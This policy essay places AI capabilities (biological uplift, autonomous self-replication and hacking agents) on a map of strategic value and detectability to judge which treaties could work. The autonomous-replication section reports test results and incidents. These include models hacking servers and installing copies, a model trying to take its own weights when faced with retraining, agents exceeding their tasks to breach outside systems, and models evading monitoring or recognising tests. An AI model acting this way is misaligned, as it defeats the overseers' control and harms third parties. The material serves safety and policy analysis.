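AI design tools weaken screening that only looks for matches to known dangerous sequences, because they can propose a sequence that does a similar job but looks different. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests having an independent AI system predict what an ordered sequence would do before a laboratory makes it. This check would not require knowing the customer's intentions, but it would have to improve as design tools do.

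DNA screening looks like the best of the three controls against novices, because there are far fewer DNA suppliers than chatbot users and a person with an unrestricted model still has to get the material. None of these controls would do much against a state, which can make its own DNA and run its own laboratories. Detecting a state programme still depends on defectors, intelligence and accidents.

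### The placement

| Entry | Strategic value | Detectability by outsiders alone | Detectability with tolerable inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice or small group using a general chatbot | Low or negative for states, high for a few groups | Medium to high for the training run, low for its use | Medium, with records from developers and DNA suppliers |
| State programme using design tools | Low for most states, medium to high for one that could confine the effects | Low for the tool, low to medium for the laboratory | Low to medium |

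The state entry belongs where strategic value is low and detection is poor, so the map predicts a treaty that rests on good faith. The Biological Weapons Convention is such a treaty, and the Soviet government broke it. If AI design tools let an attacker confine a weapon's effects, its value could rise, moving the entry towards the corner where no treaty holds. Governments might not notice, since a rival with this ability would hide it. The entry's range should therefore be wide, and it should be reviewed whenever someone demonstrates better control over how a biological agent spreads.

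The novice entry is unusual because the states that would sign a treaty have little use for the capability, which is valued by actors who would never sign one. No government gains when a novice can build a biological weapon, and a disease released in one country can spread to others. Rival states therefore share an interest in keeping the capability from everyone else, even if each suspects the other of running a secret programme. In 2004, without any agreement on what programmes states themselves might be hiding, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states to stop armed groups and individuals from getting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

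An agreement on the spread of biological uplift would also be easier to check than one on its development. An evaluator can learn whether a public chatbot helps with forbidden requests by asking it, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. A government could send test orders to foreign DNA suppliers to see whether they screen. Neither check requires an inspector to enter a laboratory or learn a military secret, so both would disclose little sensitive information.

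A single supplier that did not screen, or a single developer that published a capable model without safeguards, could undermine the agreement by serving customers in any country. Governments would also have to accept some commercial cost, and countries that want easier access to biological technology already suspect that transfer controls exist to hold them back. These disputes are about trade and medicine, so they would remain even though the weapon has little value to most states.

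A state with a secret programme could sign the agreement and comply with it, because denying the weapon to novices would not hinder that programme. This makes the agreement easier to reach, but other governments should not treat a state's signature as evidence that it has no programme.

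## Placing autonomous replication

Governments have run programmes for cyber offence and biological weapons, but none has announced one for AI that copies itself beyond its owner's control. The ability could appear anyway in AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own with the help of other software. An agent that is good at ordinary computer work already has most of the skills involved.

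This entry covers an agent that can get hold of computers, install a working copy of its weights on them and keep the copy running despite ordinary security, without human help at any step. The actor is a state that builds such an agent or hosts a company that does, and the development route is general training.

### The skills an agent would need

| Part | What the agent has to do | Ordinary work that uses the same skill |
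|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Get money, accounts and machines with suitable chips | Renting cloud computing for a customer |
| Copying weights | Move the model to a new machine and start it there | Installing a model on a company's own servers |
| Persisting | Keep the copy running through faults and attempts to remove it | Keeping a payment system online |

A company that sells agents to run its customers' computers wants them to be good at everything in the right-hand column. The same work is autonomous replication when nobody has approved it. An agent that takes over machines instead of renting them also needs hacking skills, which general training has already produced.

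Testers have had trouble drawing this line. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gave agents realistic maintenance tasks on a server cluster, without asking them to copy themselves, to see whether heavy demand or scarce resources would prompt them to do so. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) used a similar set-up, and more than half of the models it tested tried to replicate under such pressure. But cloud software routinely starts extra copies of a program when demand rises, so an agent that does the same has misbehaved only if it exceeded its permissions.

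### What the tests have found

*RepliBench*, an early test published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025, has 86 tasks in 20 families, covering how an agent gets resources, takes model weights out of their owner's systems, installs them elsewhere and keeps them running. The five frontier models it tested could rent cloud machines, write programs that spread by themselves and take weights from weakly protected systems. They struggled to pass the identity checks that financial firms require and to set up copies that last. *RepliBench* concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving rapidly. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had better than even odds of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 families. That is a generous measure, since a model that succeeds on one try in 15 has about a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in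 ten.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* followed 11 of the families over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. Models did best at getting money and computing power, and worst at installing copies of themselves and keeping access to the machines. AISI cautioned that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to.

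Testing each step separately can't show whether an agent can complete the whole sequence. Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They gave an agent a single instruction to break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

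| Model | Released | Successes in runs where the model did not refuse | Success rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | – | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

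The Claude and GPT models installed an open Qwen model rather than copies of themselves, because their own weights stay on their developers' servers. The Qwen models copied themselves. In one trial, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to the United States, Finland and India, with each copy breaking into the next machine. The spread took 2 hours 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it.

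The targets were easy. Each had one simple flaw, login details that the agent could find, and no defences. The researchers also gave the agent the target's address and made sure the machine had suitable chips. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle would be finding such machines on the open internet, where they are still rare.

Whether the copies would multiply depends on the same arithmetic as an epidemic:

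new copies per copy = suitable targets attacked before removal × success rate

A larger Qwen model succeeded in 6 per cent of runs on the third machine in a chain. At that rate, to replace itself, a copy would have to attack about 17 suitable machines before someone removed it. At 33 per cent, it would have to attack three. If copies find fewer targets than they need, they die out, regardless of how capable the model is.

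*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an October review, rates the evidence for autonomous replication as speculative and conflicting. It weighs two 2025 studies, RepliBench and an experiment in which a model with direct access to the target copied itself in 70 per cent of attempts. Neither put a model through a realistic chain of obstacles. The Palisade experiment is more realistic because the model also has to break into the target, but it doesn't have to search for targets or face a human defender.

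Whether a model would try to replicate itself is a separate question from whether it can. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents describing plans to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to take its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, against 0.5 per cent in the comparison group. AISI had seen no spontaneous replication attempts by the time of its trends report.

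A test in July 2026 produced behaviour closer to persistence. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with internet access. In 10 of them, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. One agent left public messages inviting other agents to cooperate and explaining how to reuse accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them, so work from one run helped later runs. No model copied itself or tried to break out of the test environment.

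The leading developers no longer treat replication as a reason to hold back a model. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in its 2024 safety policy and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026, while OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not affect releases. Anthropic still listed a model escaping and operating independently as one of eight routes to harm in a 2026 risk report.

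### What a state would gain

A state gains little from software it cannot recall. The American officials who gave up biological weapons in 1969 had a similar worry, that the agents could spread back to their own side. An early example in computing is the self-copying program that Robert Morris, a graduate student, released in 1988. It spread much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of machines, a sizeable part of the internet at the time.

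Air and colleagues argue that state-backed hackers and criminals have reasons to want self-spreading agents, such as evading sanctions, collecting intelligence or keeping access to a network after its owner has tried to remove them. These uses are real, but almost all of them work better if the operator can still give orders. Criminals who hijack thousands of computers usually keep a channel for commanding them. Such groups want replication they can control, though they might risk losing that control.

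Armed forces may have a stronger motive, because they want systems that survive attack. In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at the research organisation RAND, designed a communications network for the US Air Force that would keep working after an enemy destroyed many of its parts. The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a partly automatic system meant to let a small duty crew launch nuclear missiles if an attack had killed the leadership. Perimeter shows that a government can give up some central control to make sure a weapon survives, though people still had to take the last step.

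The same planners could want an agent that moves to another machine when an enemy destroys its own, especially for drones or ships that have lost contact with headquarters. Commanders could get most of this benefit by approving the copies beforehand and restricting them to military machines. Letting the agent choose its own machines adds little unless the enemy can find all the approved ones.

| Question | Replication beyond recall | The agent skills behind it |
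|---|---|---|
| Effect | Low to medium | High: does skilled work at scale |
| Reliability | Low: suitable machines are rare | Medium to high, and rising |
| Control over the effect | Low by definition | Medium to high |
| Lack of substitutes | Low: approved backups, ordinary self-spreading programs | High |
| Exclusivity | Low: open models can do it in tests | Low to medium |
| Duration | Uncertain | Medium |
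| Defensive use | Low to medium: surviving an attack | High: protects networks |
| Economic worth | None | High |
| **Overall** | **Low or negative, perhaps medium for some armed forces** | **High** |

The scores in the two columns are further apart than any pair of scores for cyber offence or biological uplift. A treaty's chances depend on which of the two things scored it would take away.

### Who could tell that a model has the skill

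As with hacking, outsiders can notice a large training run but cannot tell how much skill at autonomous replication it is producing. The smaller Qwen models run on a single chip that rents for one or two dollars an hour, so watching data centres would not help much with models like these.

Testing helps more. Anyone can test an open-weight model, and Air and colleagues tested the Claude and GPT models through the companies' APIs. A high score proves that a model has the skill, but a low score is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a model can underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could evade monitoring undetected when testers told it to. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests up to 2025 and found no model planning to underperform unprompted, though it acknowledged that its monitors might have missed some.

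Models also increasingly recognise tests. Anthropic reviewed audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43 per cent of them, the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much this changed the model's behaviour or in which direction.

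A rival government cannot test a model that its developer keeps private, and even friendly outsiders depend on the developer's terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluation group METR, had only Anthropic's own report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions, but a state would be unlikely to accept the same terms from a rival.

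### Who could notice an escape

An escaped model would leave traces, because it has to move a very large file, use costly chips and probably search networks for new machines. But administrators of AI systems see large transfers and busy chips every day. Each new copy in the Palisade experiment also took only 30 to 60 minutes, which Air and colleagues compare with a 2024 estimate by the security firm Mandiant that organisations typically take 10 days to detect an intruder.

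No model is publicly known to have escaped and copied itself, but four incidents in 2026 give some idea of how quickly people would find out if one did. In each, a model went beyond its test or task and reached outside systems.

| Began | What happened | Who found out | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | An early Claude Opus 4.6 got into another organisation's system | Anthropic, searching its own records | About seven months |
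| 19 June | An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal | OpenAI, searching its own records | Up to eight weeks |
| July | OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Days |
| 25 July | Agents in AISI's tests targeted outside people and projects | AISI, from unusual network traffic | Three days |

Anthropic found the January case late because its first search missed some records. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). Hugging Face did notice the intruders, and *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models they were.

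The Medicare case shows how much outsiders can depend on the developer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get private data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a Medicare statistics service and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed the responsible Australian agency at an inbox for public tips. Staff first saw the email about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it.

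Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, said this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that the incident might also have affected three other government systems.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or kept its access. The case may understate how detectable an escape would be, because a model that left working copies behind would give its victims more chances to notice. It may also overstate detectability, because OpenAI had complete records of the agent's actions and chose to search them. A copy running on someone else's server would leave its developer no such records, and a military laboratory would have less reason to disclose an escape.

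Faster reporting would fix only part of the delay. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, suggests that companies report serious incidents within about 72 hours. If the 72 hours had started when OpenAI recorded the breach, Australia would have heard by mid-August, eight weeks after the breach happened.

### Red lines and mutual loss of control

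Scientists have called for a ban on autonomous replication for several years. In March 2024 researchers from China and Western countries, including Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, signed a statement in Beijing with five red lines, one of which was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people and dozens of organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which gave self-replication as an example and asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026, which they have not done. A later statement, with tens of thousands of signatures, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

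Supporters of these calls argue that a system nobody controls threatens every state, including the one that built it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make this case most fully in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They say many experts put the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent, and point out that the nuclear industry and many other fields take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so they want both countries to lead the agreement. Their draft limits the scale of training and some research, and does not single out any one skill.

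A simple calculation shows when the argument works. A state goes ahead with a risky agent if

its own gain > its own share of the expected damage

Suppose three powers would each gain 12 units from building such agents, and each project carries expected damage of 30 units, spread evenly among them. Each power compares its gain of 12 with its 10-unit share of the damage from its own project and goes ahead. When all three do so, each gains 12 and loses 30, so all would be better off with a ban. If the expected damage is only 3 units per project, each loses 3 in total, comes out 9 ahead and has no reason to sign a ban. These figures are invented, but governments do disagree about the size of the damage. GCSP reports that loss of control is the most debated of the four extreme AI risks on which the major powers' concerns are converging, and the hardest to define.

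### Whether low value makes agreement easy

If states gain little from uncontrolled replication, it looks like the easiest of the three capabilities to ban, depending on what the ban covers. A ban on models that have the skill would now cover most capable agents, so states would give up the gains listed in the right-hand column of the value table. It would also come too late for the Qwen models, which anyone can download.

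Most states would give up almost nothing by agreeing not to deliberately build a system that replicates beyond recall. But such a ban would also prevent little, since the likelier danger is an agent that nobody designed for the purpose. Both kinds of ban have a weakness, and the Beijing wording partly avoids the choice between them, because whether a system is "able" to copy itself depends on its surroundings as well as its skill. A capable model may be unable to leave a well-guarded data centre with controls on its weights and people watching its actions. On this reading, states could keep their agents if they contained their models.

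Containment costs money and slows work, but it does not take away the capability. Each rival wants the other's models to stay contained, but a government that hopes to steal a rival's weights would prefer weak security. An inspector who learned how a laboratory protects its models would also learn how to bypass that protection.

The low score for value could be wrong for some states, just as the American view that biological weapons had little value was wrong for the Soviet Union. A government confident that it could control a self-copying agent might value it for survival or sabotage, and other states would have little chance of finding out.

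### The placement

| Entry | Strategic value | Detectability by outsiders alone | Detectability with tolerable inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| General agent that could replicate | High, because of its other skills | Medium to high for the training run; low for the skill until outsiders can test the model | Medium |
| System built to replicate beyond recall | Low or negative for most states, up to medium for some armed forces | Low | Low to medium |

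The general agent is near cyber offence, where the map predicts no treaty on development. The purpose-built system is near the biological state programme, where states may make an agreement based on good faith but cannot easily check compliance. A single score for "autonomous replication" would average the two and describe neither accurately.

The value score for the purpose-built system would rise if a military showed that it could direct self-copying agents and shut them down reliably. Both detectability scores would rise if cloud companies and other owners of large numbers of chips had to report models running on their machines without permission. A real escape could matter more than either of these developments because it would give governments a shared estimate of the damage. But by then they might have to find the copies before they could negotiate about them.

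## From a position on the map to a kind of agreement

The table compares the three AI capabilities with the chemical, biological and nuclear cases. The last column shows what states did about the weapons and what the map predicts for AI.

| Entry | Strategic value | Detectability by outsiders alone | Detectability with tolerable inspections | Outcome or prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, late 1980s | Low to medium for a nuclear power, medium to high for a weaker state | Low for production, medium for large stocks | High for declared stocks, low to medium for hidden ones | Ban with inspectors; most comply, Syria cheated |
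| Biological weapons, about 1970 | Low in American eyes, high in Soviet eyes | Low | Low | Ban without inspectors; the Soviet Union cheated |
| A first nuclear weapon | Medium with a nuclear ally, high without one | Low to medium | High at declared sites, low to medium elsewhere | Ban with inspectors; nearly all comply |
| Nuclear weapons above a cap | Low to medium | Medium | High | Cap, largely kept while inspections lasted |
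| The last nuclear weapons | High | Low | Low | No nuclear power has agreed |
| General model that can hack | High | Medium to high for the training run, low for the skill | Medium | No treaty on development |
| Specialist fine-tuned for attack | Medium to high | Low | Low to medium | No treaty on development |
| Ordinary model with hacking tools | Medium to high | Low | Low | No treaty on development |
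| Chatbot that helps novices make a biological weapon | Low or negative for states, high for a few groups | Medium to high for the training run, low for its use | Medium | Agreement to limit spread |
| State biological programme using design tools | Low for most states, medium to high for one that could confine the effects | Low for the tool, low to medium for the laboratory | Low to medium | Ban that rests on good faith |
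| General agent that could replicate | High | Medium to high for the training run, low for the skill until outsiders can test it | Medium | No treaty on development |
| System built to replicate beyond recall | Low or negative for most states, up to medium for some armed forces | Low | Low to medium | Ban that rests on good faith |

No AI entry scores high on detectability with inspections. The historical limits that inspectors could check well all covered something countable, such as tonnes of declared nerve agent or missiles at a base, whereas a skill inside a model can't be counted.

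Several AI rows also describe the same model. A general model that can hack is usually also the agent that could copy itself and, without its safeguards, the chatbot that could help a novice make a weapon. A treaty on that model would affect all three rows.

People negotiating an AI agreement might most like to copy the missile cap. The superpowers gave up little by accepting it because each had more missiles than it needed. AI has no obvious equivalent of surplus missiles, since a state has a capability at some level rather than in some quantity. The closest a state can come to a similarly small concession is to give up some secrecy about a model while keeping the model.

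### When cheating pays

The earlier calculation of when cheating pays can be written for any treaty. Let G be the gain if nobody discovers the violation in time, L the loss if someone does, and p the chance of discovery. Cheating pays when

(1 − p) × G > p × L

so a treaty deters cheating only if

p > G / (G + L)

If the gain is 1 and the loss is 4, p has to exceed 20 per cent, which even patchy intelligence might achieve. If the gain is 9 and the loss is 1, p has to exceed 90 per cent, which few inspection systems could reliably achieve for hidden work.

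Heavier punishment can make up for poor detection. Suppose a careful violator faces only a 23 per cent chance of discovery, as in the earlier example of combined monitoring methods. If the gain from violating is 9, the loss from being caught would have to be about 30 to deter that violator.

The formula leaves out the fear of falling behind. A government may cheat because it expects its rival to, even if it would prefer that neither did. Let F be the loss from complying while a rival cheats, and q the chance that the rival is cheating. If cheating too would cancel that loss, deterrence requires

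p > (G + q × F) / (G + L)

If q is 20 per cent and F is 10, a gain of 1 and a loss of 4 raise the required chance of detection from 20 to 60 per cent. A gain of 9 and a loss of 1 raise it to 110 per cent, so no inspection system could deter cheating. Since q is a belief, a false accusation can weaken a treaty as much as a real violation. Inspections that reassure governments therefore help even if they never catch anyone.

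Late detection also weakens deterrence, because p includes only discoveries made in time. If inspectors eventually uncover 80 per cent of violations, but only a quarter of those before the violator has the capability, p is 20 per cent. Outsiders learned the truth about the Soviet biological programme only after it had run for about two decades.

L must also be the loss a violator expects, which can be smaller than the loss the treaty threatens. If a treaty threatens a loss of 4 but governments impose it one time in four, L is 1. With a gain of 1, the required chance of detection rises from 20 to 50 per cent. Inspectors found a discrepancy in North Korea's plutonium accounts, but the country still built the bomb.

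Nobody can measure these quantities, and leaders do not decide by formula. The calculation is most useful for comparing two versions of a treaty, because negotiators then have to say which quantity each version would change.

### Five kinds of agreement

| Kind of agreement | Where it fits | What a state gives up | What others can check | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on inputs | High value, but development needs a large, countable input | The largest new models | Chips and data centres | Inspectors' accounts of nuclear material |
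| Limit on spread | Low value to states, high value to armed groups | Some sales and open releases | Public models and DNA suppliers | UN Security Council Resolution 1540 |
| Notification and testing | High value, and a skill that outsiders cannot see | Some secrecy and surprise | Whether announcements match visible activity | The 1988 agreement on notice of missile launches |
| Rule of conduct | Hidden development, visible use | Certain targets or methods | The effects of an attack, and who caused it | The 2015 norms for cyberspace |
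| No treaty | High value, and nothing visible in time | Nothing | Nothing | Anti-satellite weapons in the Cold War |

Negotiators can apply several of these kinds of agreement to the same model. For a general frontier model, notification and testing look the most achievable, because they let states keep the capability.

A duty to give notice also makes other signs more informative. It makes an unannounced training run a violation whatever the owner was training, so outsiders only have to find the site and don't have to work out its purpose, which they can't do. Without the duty, a satellite photograph of an undeclared data centre isn't evidence of a violation, because building the data centre is legal.

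Governments already have some of the parts of an agreement. GCSP notes that South Korean rules and a Chinese standards framework both use a threshold of roughly 10²⁶ FLOP to identify the most advanced systems. In June 2026 Trump ordered US agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. GCSP also proposes a common list of incidents that companies should report, including stolen weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks, failed biological safeguards and loss of control. That list covers all three capabilities on the map, but a treaty would still have to provide for sharing the reports with other countries.

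Agreements to limit the spread of AI capabilities suit the risk of novices using AI to make biological weapons, since rival governments want to prevent it. Rules of conduct suit cyber offence, as well as specialist models and ordinary models with added tools, whose development outsiders are very unlikely to detect.

States could make a simple pledge not to build AI systems designed to replicate beyond anyone's ability to recall them. Other governments could hardly check whether states were keeping the pledge, but it might still help people inside a secret project, who could cite it when they refused to work on the project or reported it.

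### What a treaty on compute would cover

A cap on training compute would limit hacking, biological knowledge and agent skills together, because one training run produces all of them. It would also cover dangerous skills that nobody had thought to test for, and negotiators would not have to define a "hacking model".

A broad cap requires a state to give up more than a narrow ban does, but it may be easier to enforce. Suppose a government values a new frontier model at 12 units, 3 of which come from hacking, and would lose 4 units if caught. These figures and the detection chances below are invented.

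| Treaty | Gain from cheating | Detection needed | Detection available | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on models fine-tuned for attack | 3 | 3/7 = 43% | 10% | No |
| Cap on large training runs | 12 | 12/16 = 75% | 80% | Yes |

The cap deters cheating because the training run is large enough to notice. But governments would first have to agree to give up 12 units, most of which come from ordinary economic uses.

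Scher and colleagues have written the most detailed draft of such a treaty. It would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴, so both runs would have been prohibited. People could keep using existing models. Outside monitored sites, nobody could gather more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

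A council led by the United States and China would run the agreement. Inspectors would initially need ongoing physical access to the chips, and engineers would then try to replace much of that access with tamper-resistant devices. The draft relies on sanctions and visa bans for enforcement, and allows the coalition to disrupt a dangerous project if these fail.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets, impose costs on industry and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative is a serious risk of human extinction. A government that puts the risk much lower would see the treaty as a very large sacrifice.

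A compute cap would not cover much of the lower part of the map. Models fine-tuned for attack, ordinary models with added tools, biological design tools and the narrow military models that Gupta and Reddie describe could stay under the limit. The draft tries to close part of this gap by restricting research, which is harder to monitor than chips. The draft's compute threshold would also become less effective as algorithms improved.

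### The dispute over AI treaties

Much of the disagreement about AI treaties comes from people placing different things on the map. Vaynman and Volpe consider AI as a technology that armies and businesses use widely. They put it in their dead zone and would rather regulate behaviour.

Hickey (2024), who worked at OpenAI, builds on their theory in *The GPT Dilemma* but separately scores a model's inputs, its capabilities, the systems people build around it, and how they deploy those systems. Military and civilian uses overlap at every stage. A model for medical diagnosis could also help with battlefield triage, and one that plans commercial deliveries could plan military supply. Hickey finds compute the most promising input for telling military uses from civilian ones.

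Hickey also thinks governments and companies can make the uses easier to distinguish. Companies can publish clear rules on which military customers they serve and how. States can agree on red lines, share more information and limit particular weapon platforms, as the INF Treaty did. Inspectors can check platform limits without inspecting a model, because they can count launchers or aircraft whatever software these run. But platform limits don't cover cyber offence, which needs no weapon platform.

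Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine a much narrower entry, a national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. They argue that the assumptions of those who want the United States to race also make racing self-defeating. If the first state to build superintelligence could dominate all others, its rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Losing control of such a powerful system would threaten the state that built it. Even if the system stayed under control, it would give the people running it enough power to end democracy at home.

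They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs below, which are invented, show the difference for one state.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 1 |
| Race, in a trust dilemma | 3 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the rival does. In the trust dilemma, a state does best if both hold back, and it races only if it expects the rival to race. If x is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is better when

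4x > 3x + (1 − x)

or when x is above 50 per cent. Verification then has an easier job, because it only has to convince each side that the other is holding back.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that states could verify such a limit. They argue that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and stay outside the wider economy. These are the features of Vaynman and Volpe's permissive zone. Their argument depends on the project staying separate from civilian work. The companies most likely to build superintelligence also train general models for businesses and armies, so an inspector might see only a larger version of an ordinary training run.

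The trust dilemma also depends on governments believing in the danger. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that if AI improved military power gradually, other states could keep up and the first developer would not gain a decisive advantage. A government that expects gradual gains, or is sure it can stay in control, may see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose deterrence by sabotage. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks that degrade a training run and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI powers are already in this position. They would pair deterrence with joint efforts to keep chips and dangerous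 models away from terrorists.

A state can sabotage a forbidden project without signing a treaty or waiting for other governments to agree on sanctions, and this makes the project harder to carry out. But the state still has to find the project in time, so sabotage works best against the same large sites that a treaty could monitor. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend openness about data centres and clear warnings about how a conflict would escalate, which states would probably have to negotiate. An attack also can't destroy copies of model weights stored elsewhere, and the strikes on Iran left inspectors knowing less about its uranium. Katzke and Futerman regard such attacks as one of the main dangers of a race, since a limited strike could start a war between nuclear powers.

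Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject treaties altogether. Their paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia, argues that the "count-and-cap" logic of arms control does not apply to AI because it is a general-purpose capability. The same model can write a legal brief, a phishing message and a protein design on the same day without any change to an inventory. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, manufacturing tools and know-how without negotiating. They cite estimates that the West's control of these inputs will lose half its effectiveness in five to ten years. They also disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, using ideas developed in conversation with them, and that they edited it.

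Their point about models is sound, and the low scores for detecting skills reflect it. But they go too far in saying that inspections and ceilings cannot work for computing power. The export controls they favour also require governments to know where chips go, and their own examples of smuggling show how hard this is. A treaty could at least require the buyer's country to help track the chips.

Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat on any agreement while American courts hold American companies to it. This sets q close to 100 per cent in the cheating calculation. If q were that high, almost any treaty on a valuable capability would fail, whether on AI or anything else. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations during the Cold War. But under the INF Treaty and START I, Moscow destroyed large numbers of missiles while American inspectors checked.

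### Diplomacy up to December 2026

So far the United States and China have chosen measures that require little sacrifice from either side. They agreed at a Beijing summit in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials favoured the talks because Washington could learn about Chinese advances and weaknesses. Beijing therefore risks revealing that information. According to GCSP, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that month that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists. The protocol would limit the spread of these models.

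The first US-China dialogue on AI took place in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed on a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that nobody had said which incidents would count. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

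Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent spoke first of human involvement in "any" military decision that uses AI and then of "major" military operations, a much smaller category. The official Chinese account, in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump*, reports Xi's call to keep AI under human control but does not mention an agreement on military decisions.

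Other states can usually see when a rule of conduct is broken, for example when someone attacks a hospital. A rule that people must take part in military decisions is also a rule of conduct, but a missile strike looks the same whether an officer or a program chose the target, so compliance would rest on good faith.

Neither country has agreed to cap chips or training. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. This is closer to the policy Dodge and Hochberg want, and it makes a cap harder to negotiate. By declaring where its chips are, China would help Washington find and close the smuggling routes that supply some of them.

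Independent researchers are preparing for more ambitious agreements. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by twelve researchers from China and other countries, including Ding, who worked on the strategic-asset formula. They examine how to turn broad goals into specific claims that each side could check, and discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They say the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. Such joint work could make the eventual tools easier to trust, since neither side would have to accept equipment that only the other had designed.

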